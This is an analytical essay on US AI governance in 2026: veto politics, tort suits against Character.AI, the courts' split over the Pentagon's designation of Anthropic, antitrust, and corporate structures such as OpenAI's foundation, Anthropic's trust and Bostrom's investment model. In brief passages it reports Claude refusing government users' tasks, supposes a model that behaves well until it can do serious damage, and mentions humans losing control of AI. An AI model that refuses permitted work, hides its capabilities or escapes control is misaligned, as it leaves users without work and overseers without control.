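The veto may affect how strict a law is more than whether one passes. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains lawmaking through the few people whose consent decides the outcome. Suppose AI rules run from 0, meaning none, to 10, meaning strict licensing of everything, and each politician accepts any bill closer to their preference than having no law. Someone who prefers 3 will then accept anything up to 6. If senators are ranked from most to least keen on regulation and the 60th prefers 3, a bill as strict as 6 can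 survive a filibuster. But if the president prefers 1, he will sign nothing above 2. Congress can override him on bills up to 4 if the 67th senator and enough of the House prefer 2.

Juan Londono (2026), a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, draws much the same conclusion in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He sees the veto as an opening for a light law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

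President Trump's position on AI regulation may be hard to classify. His administration opposes heavy regulation but has already stopped one company's models and asked another to limit a launch. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach. Because Trump can already restrict models without published criteria, he might object more to the bill's criteria than to its licensing. Hashim suggests that electoral defeat, public worry and softer opposition from AI companies could persuade him to sign a strong bill anyway, which is possible but speculative.

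### The case for restraint

Londono argues that rigid rules could stifle a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. He also points out that more powerful models will carry more risk. If the government tightens the rules with every advance, companies will never have a stable policy to plan around.

The July FRONTIER Act is an example of the rigidity he fears, because it let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If a model trained with as little computing power as DeepSeek's became dangerous, the regulator would need Congress to lower the threshold, while a developer whose larger model was harmless would keep filing reports.

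But the lack of a statute did not stop the government from interfering with developers in June, and vetoing every pending bill would not change its export-control powers. Someone who shares Londono's fear of heavy-handed government has good reason to want at least the section of the July FRONTIER Act that makes emergency orders expire and requires the government to defend them before a judge.

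## What courts can and cannot do

Courts can act on AI without waiting for Congress or the White House. They make developers pay for harm, and they stop governments from treating developers unlawfully. They also settle disputes over who controls a developer, such as *Musk v. Altman*, but they decide those cases under company law.

### Making developers pay

An American whom an AI system has injured can usually sue for negligence, product liability or both. To win a negligence case, the victim has to prove four things:

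1. The developer had a duty to take reasonable care, usually because it could foresee harming people like the victim.
2. It breached that duty. Under a well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the likely harm multiplied by its probability.
3. The breach caused the harm, which would not have happened otherwise and was a foreseeable result.
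4. The victim suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises, such as injury or death.

Product liability changes the second step by requiring the victim to prove that the product was defective instead of that the maker was careless. A product may be defective, for instance, because a safer design was feasible or because the maker didn't warn of a danger.

The lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots playing characters, show how far this old law can apply to AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The company argued that the constitutional protection of free speech covered the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a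 product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states.

Garcia was able to sue without a new agency or AI statute. A suit also gives the victim a right to demand internal documents, and it can cover a model that the developer never released, if that model harms somebody. The threat of damages may have helped persuade Character.AI to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, though by then legislators and regulators were pressing it too. Because the cases settled, no appeal court decided whether a chatbot is a product, and the next family to sue will have to argue the point again.

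Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The buyer in such a sale can usually take the business free of old claims, and anyone still waiting for damages shares the proceeds with the other creditors. Liability can therefore fail even when the harm is of ordinary size and the victim knows whom to sue.

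### Harms too large to pay for

Frontier models could do damage that no company could pay for. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at roughly $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. At that price, a million deaths would cost $13 trillion, or 130 times the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, the threat of having to pay damages gives it no further reason to avoid one ten times worse.

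Other harms are hard to trace. If an unknown hacker uses a model that anyone can download, the victim may never learn which model it was, and a court may decide that the hacker's crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, caused the loss. Compensation also comes too late for irreversible harms, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system, after which courts might no longer exist.

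Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After smaller accidents, courts would make developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the uninsurable risks they had taken.

Suppose a flaw in a model will probably cause 20 accidents costing $5 million each, and also has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $100 million for the accidents and $1 billion for the catastrophe. Ordinary damages cover only the accidents, so the developer has no financial reason to spend $300 million fixing the flaw. Under a simple version of Weil's scheme, the courts would spread the catastrophe's $1 billion expected cost over the 20 cases, adding $50 million to each. The developer would then expect to pay $1.1 billion in damages, so it would fix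 the flaw.

One obstacle is that the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. The punitive damages in the example are ten times the compensation, and they would be a hundred times the compensation if the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000. Judges have sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that might have happened, which would help justify larger awards. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and almost everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it.

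The scheme also requires someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. It also needs smaller accidents with the same cause to happen first. If a model behaved well until it could do serious damage, courts would have no earlier case to work with. Economists might add that developers capture only part of AI's benefits, so charging them for all of its risks could keep useful models off the market.

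Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which partly addresses the bankruptcy problem and makes an insurer price the risk before release. But only a legislature can realistically impose that requirement, so liability with mandatory insurance loses much of its advantage in speed.

### The Pentagon's two designations

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how well courts can protect a developer from the government. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it began to demand terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

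On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

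Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* compares them. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces is narrower than the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers more of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review the use of the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

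Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco took 17 days to respond. On 26 March she blocked the Section 3252 designation and both of the wider bans while the case went on. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* reported that she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government makes an American company a potential saboteur. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

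The judges in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order. They weighed the harm of a contained financial loss for one company against the harm of judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war, and took no position on who was right. They promised a quick hearing and held it in May.

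Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. The lawsuit had made the government hand over the records behind its decision, and the entire rationale in them was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach into Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other whose workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing and gone beyond the statute. Anthropic lost a separate claim, drawing on the steel seizure case of 1952, that the president had exceeded his powers.

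On 25 September the D.C. Circuit decided the other way, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 act as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it refuses to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic trains its restrictions into every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

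| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| First decision | Designation blocked after 23 days | Designation left in force after 36 days |
| Full decision | Unlawful, after 177 days | Lawful, after 206 days |
| Does the company need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |

The rulings are partly compatible, because the two statutes define the risk differently and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded from the same events that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

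Neither ruling is final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said in August that the government would probably appeal. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

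### What nine months cost

By early December the designation under the 2018 act had been in force for nine months. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence for so large a loss is mixed. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But when Anthropic gave Lin its estimate of several billion dollars in 2026, it assumed that all the government's measures would stay in place, and she blocked the broadest of them within a month. The judges in Washington also noted signs that the publicity had won Anthropic customers.

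The delay also did harm that a later victory cannot repair. On 6 March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the military may by then have rebuilt its systems around other suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. The worry for AI safety is that developers will hesitate to refuse uses they consider dangerous.

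The Pentagon's concern had a basis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the court's opinion that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty these refusals create for commanders. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin always allowed, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

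The courts checked a misdirected institution fairly well on the widest punishments but much less well on the narrower one. They also made the government's reasons public, which nobody managed to do for the June export controls. But the executive chooses which statute to invoke, and after the September ruling, an official who wants to exclude a troublesome supplier has a strong reason to choose the 2018 act.

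### Old statutes and major questions

Judges also decide whether a statute gives an agency a power at all. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to two measures against COVID-19.

*Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) concerned a ban on evicting tenants that covered at least 80% of the country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had relied on a 1944 law that allows measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states, reasoning that evicted people move in with others and spread the virus. But the law also lists examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court thought these showed what kind of measure Congress had in mind. The justices said it was hard to see what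 the CDC could not do under its reading of the law, and gave free grocery deliveries to the sick as an example of what that reading might allow.

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring employers with at least 100 staff, some 84 million people in all, to have them vaccinated or tested weekly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) may regulate dangers at work, and the majority held that a virus people can catch anywhere is not an occupational danger merely because they can also catch it at work. The same day, the Court allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive federal health funding, because setting conditions for patients' safety was much closer to what the health department had always done.

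Licensing every frontier model under an export or emergency law would resemble the eviction ban, because the government would be using a few general words, written for another purpose, to control a whole industry. Requiring about five developers to report their safety tests is far more modest and would be hard to call a major question. Citing national security gives the government some protection, but it can still lose. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs, although only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine.

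A government can act under a doubtful power for a time before a court stops it. The CDC's ban lasted almost a year before the Court ended it, while OSHA's rule lasted ten weeks. Neither period would cover the three years or so that it might take to set up a better institution.

Like *Loper Bright*, the doctrine gives the White House a reason to send private letters instead of writing rules. An order to a single company affects less of the economy and is easier to defend as a security judgement. Someone worried about favouritism would want judges to be strictest with these orders.

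### The antitrust suit

Courts can also obstruct a safety measure by applying an old law as it stands. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

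*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the executives' public statements. Those statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because four people can praise an idea in public without agreeing to do anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals does not by itself suggest an agreement.

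If AI companies agreed on a common pace of development, safety would be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety because Congress had already decided in favour of it. Plaintiffs who win can also recover three times their losses. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise against discussing such an agreement, so the law can prevent a joint slowdown before any judge has ruled on one.

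The best case for an antitrust exemption is that any company may slow down alone, but it then risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to put an exemption for AI into the annual defence bill.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect the companies' motives, because an agreement to slow down could also keep prices high and shut out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out voting for an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade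 Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. Altman said that safety work could begin without an exemption.

AI companies can probably share test results and warn each other about dangerous flaws under existing antitrust law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for sharing information, but it would offer little protection for a joint limit on training, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the judges who hear their cases.

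The president's power to approve agreements under the Defense Production Act offers a middle way between a blanket antitrust exemption and none. Officials would supervise the companies' meetings, which would address the fear of a secret cartel better than a blanket exemption would, and Congress would not have to pass anything. But the administration has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, so the officials who would have to approve such an agreement currently oppose the idea.

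## Corporate law as a form of AI governance

The people who run an AI developer make most of the decisions about its models, and outsiders never hear about many of those decisions. Corporate law determines who those people are, whose interests they must consider and who can remove them. It is the existing institution best placed to steer companies' internal decisions, and it applies to training and internal use as much as to products on sale.

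*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a legal conference in Hamburg, gives an example of how much such decisions can matter. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user's account for planning gun violence. Safety staff urged the company to tell the authorities. Its leaders decided that the case did not meet the company's own threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat, and closed the account instead. The same person carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, in February 2026.

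### Who can enforce company law

Directors of an American company owe it duties of care and loyalty. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, this normally means serving the shareholders' financial interests. But judges rarely second-guess an honest and informed decision, so a board can hold back a risky model on the grounds that this protects the company's long-term value.

The board has less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to control a public forum, he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duties.

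Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. An AI company's directors could likewise be liable if they never asked for safety reports, but usually not if they read the reports and released the model anyway.

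A company can change these defaults in its charter, which works as its constitution. The charter can create classes of shares with different voting rights, so the people who own most of the company need not control it. It can also make the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

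The public cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Delaware law reserves such suits for shareholders who own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. A 2% stake at that valuation would be worth $30 billion, but a small investment fund can afford $2 million in shares, so the listing made the duty easier to enforce. A court would still consider only whether the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that someone of sound judgement could approve.

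Charities have no shareholders, and their boards usually choose their own successors. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue if a charity misuses its assets or abandons its purpose.

| Tool | What it controls | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties | Honesty, care and attention to major risks | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf |
| Charter and share classes | Who elects and removes directors | Holders of the shares concerned |
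| Public benefit duty | Whether directors weigh the public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Charity law | Whether a charity keeps to its purpose | Mainly state attorneys general |
| Securities law | Whether statements to investors are accurate | The federal securities regulator and investors |

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The fullest case for building AI governance on company law is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). The model, OGI for short, has five features:

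- people, funds and governments around the world can buy shares in the companies developing AGI;
- legal and political safeguards make it hard for any government to seize those companies;
- the companies have stronger internal governance than an ordinary large corporation;
- they work under a government's rules for responsible AI development, or in partnership with that government;
- countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

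Bostrom describes the current situation as a rough approximation of OGI. Accepting the model could therefore mean pushing for wider ownership, or just resisting a proposal to nationalise AI development.

In the single-company version, OGI-1, one listed company leads. Anyone may buy its ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for AI, or to founders. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government could subsidise the company, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy those rivals. In the several-company version, OGI-N, the government does none of this and developers compete, much as they do now.

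He does not choose between the versions. A single leader could pause to work on safety without being overtaken. Competition avoids a monopoly and lowers prices, but if one company refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it.

He gives three reasons for OGI:

1. **Tested property law.** Courts and investors have relied on property rights and company law for a long time, so these may hold up better than a scheme invented for AGI.
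2. **Wide ownership.** Powerful people in many countries would have a personal interest in protecting the companies. Rival governments could share in the profits instead of racing or sabotaging the project, and the gains would reach more people.
3. **Feasibility.** Founders and investors would keep their companies, and nobody would have to negotiate a treaty or raise huge public funds. The model could therefore work even if AGI is only a few years away.

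Events since 2025 support the claim about feasibility, because companies that develop AI have listed or filed to list their shares without any government having to plan it. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion in its own listing in June and that OpenAI had also filed confidentially.

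A weakness in the offer to foreigners also became clear the same year. Under an order like the Commerce Department's June directive, an investor in Toronto or Beijing could own part of a company but be unable to use its products. Bostrom foresaw such restrictions and accepted that rival states might build their own systems anyway, but he claims that shareholding would make them somewhat less desperate to do so.

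### What the inequality figures measure

Bostrom argues that OGI would be fairer than an American national project, and supports this with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is calculated from a curve showing what share of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the world's people hold. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

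Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If each has an equal stake in the national project and nobody else has any, the curve stays at zero for 95.8% of humanity and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it, *B*, is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient is 0.958, or about 0.96. For world share ownership, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. No standard database has this figure, so he started from 0.89, the coefficient for wealth of all kinds, and raised it because shares are more concentrated.

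The American project could close the gap between 0.96 and 0.91 by distributing just 5% of its proceeds equally to everyone in the world, which would lower its coefficient to 0.95 × 0.958, or 0.91. He points out that taxes on profits would lower the figure for OGI as well.

The share held by the top 1%, another common measure of inequality, reverses the ranking. In the national project, the best-off 1% of humanity would hold 1/4.2 of the total, or 24%. In the real world, the richest 1% own almost half of all wealth, and probably a larger share of stocks. OGI would include more people than the national project but also give more to those at the very top.

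The coefficient also does not measure control unless votes are proportional to share ownership, and at Anthropic they are not. The company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though these votes do not elect most of its directors. If the other votes were distributed like the world's shares, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.501 + 0.499 × 0.91, or 0.96, the same as for the national project.

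### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

OGI's main rivals are named after three earlier projects. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat was an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network.

| Model for AGI | Owners | Weaknesses Bostrom sees | Advantages over OGI he grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Excludes most of humanity, needs vast public funds and may concentrate power in the security services | None |
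| CERN | Many governments jointly | Slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies with staff from many countries | States might give up their own projects for it more readily |
| Intelsat | Governments, with votes largely in proportion to investment and use | Needs a treaty and public money, and leaves out private investors | More legitimacy, and probably better tax treatment for foreign members |

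None of these models would by itself prevent competing projects. The Soviet Union and its allies, for instance, built their own satellite network, Intersputnik.

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, estimates that OGI would take months to set up and that each of the other models would take years. Many entries in that comparison are Algon's own judgement. Anthropic's listing, which took less than six months from its confidential filing, is consistent with the estimate for OGI, but it covers only the ownership half of the model. The other half is government rules for AI development, which Congress has been slow to write.

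Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation could not keep pace with a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly passes human ability and keeps improving. He compares this to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field because it can't be run by regulation. The faster events move, the more depends on the values and competence of the people in charge. He proposes tying the company and the government closely together through regular meetings with a task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a formal partnership.

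This concession weakens his first reason for OGI. A few executives and officials improvising policy are not a tested institution, even if the company they are discussing has an ordinary charter. OpenAI's private negotiations with the administration over GPT-5.6 give some idea of how such an arrangement might work, and outsiders learned very little about what the two sides agreed.

### Objections to the model

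Shareholders' interests differ from the public's. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could earn $50 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the profit. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $15 billion and the release looks profitable to them.

One reply is that AGI would affect shareholders through more than their dividends, since they live in the same world as everyone else. A pension fund that owns part of every large company would also suffer from damage to the rest of the economy. Wide ownership therefore brings shareholders' interests closer to the public's, though this helps less if a few founders hold most of the votes. Bostrom adds that officials misuse their positions too. He also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation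 that neglected its mission, but under Delaware law they would first have to buy shares in it.

Votes also follow wealth, so people in poor countries would have very little say. Bostrom replies that they would have even less say in an American national project or a privately held company, and that charities or governments could buy shares for them. That is a good answer to supporters of nationalisation but a weaker one to supporters of an Intelsat model, because Intelsat had a second chamber in which every country had one vote.

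Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objects that OGI would reward founders and early investors for having increased the danger. Bostrom replies that they acted under the existing rules and that confiscating their gains afterwards would be wrong. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates did not come close to 100%.

More fundamentally, property law may not survive an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Shareholders' rights depend on courts that both the company and the government obey, and whoever controlled a vastly superior AI might ignore both courts and shareholders.

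Bostrom intends OGI only for the period before full superintelligence. He argues that American property law is at least sturdier than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, leaving foreign partners with no remedy in American courts, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, even from foreigners. There have been exceptions, as in 1935, when the Supreme Court let the government cancel promises to repay bondholders in gold.

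But a government can hurt investors without taking anything from them. The Pentagon's designation and the June directive restricted Anthropic's business but left its shares with their owners, and the Constitution rarely requires compensation for such restrictions. To make outright seizure harder, he suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, or giving a group of countries cryptographic keys that would let them shut down the data centres if enough of them agreed. Moving assets abroad would also make it harder for the host government to stop a dangerous model. In general, protecting a company from a misdirected government also limits what a well-meaning one can do in an emergency.

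OGI leaves safety rules to governments, and the paper does not specify them. Bostrom defends this by arguing that either the company or the host government could veto a dangerous project, whereas a national project would face only one veto. The second veto helps if both are real, but competition weakens the company's, and the government's depends on old powers such as export controls until Congress passes something better. OGI is a proposal about who should own AGI developers, so a country that adopted it would still need a regulator.

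### OpenAI's board and its charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Donors did not give it enough money, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm in which investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The charity's board kept control. In Denmark, charitable foundations own many businesses. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that such firms generally perform as well as ordinary companies and often take fewer risks, though there is less evidence about their benefits to society.

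On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and stepped down (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

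*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model, but it did test whether directors can enforce a decision that their staff and main investor oppose. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court intervened, but they lost because the employees could take their skills elsewhere within days. A board that wanted to halt a lucrative release would face the same threat unless it had first persuaded much of the staff.

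In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead after negotiating with the company for about a year. Under California's agreement with OpenAI, the Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business. A safety committee within the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

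This is a stronger power over releases than any state AI law provides, and the attorneys general obtained it without a new statute. But the Foundation shares many directors with the business, and Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". As a partial safeguard, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, has no vote on the business's board. Ordinarily, though, Altman or a person he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee would have to step in to overrule them.

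Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep it a charity. He wanted the for-profit structure dismantled and $150 billion paid into a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims.

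The verdict did not settle whether the founders' early promises created a charitable trust, or whether the restructuring would have breached it. Musk also runs a competing AI company, which made him an unlikely defender of OpenAI's mission. The attorneys general achieved more by bargaining before the restructuring than Musk did by suing. But their power depends on a charity controlling the company, so they have no similar power over Anthropic, Google or Meta.

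### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, but its founders thought that was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not hold them accountable for doing so. The company therefore created a trust to choose some of its directors. The trust exists to pursue a purpose rather than to enrich beneficiaries, and it has places for five trustees, who own no shares in the company. Under the design described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would first elect one of five directors and later a majority.

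The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects four directors | No |
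| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The employees' votes can affect who holds one of the trust's four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee.

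The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats as it chooses. It would need the employees' support to install a majority that the founders opposed, much as OpenAI's board needed its employees' support in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's board seats was vacant. The trust had therefore elected three of the six directors, and the chief executive could break ties (loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Fortune reported in June that a large majority of shareholders could also dissolve the trust. The charter does not explain how, and loops infers that the procedure is in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

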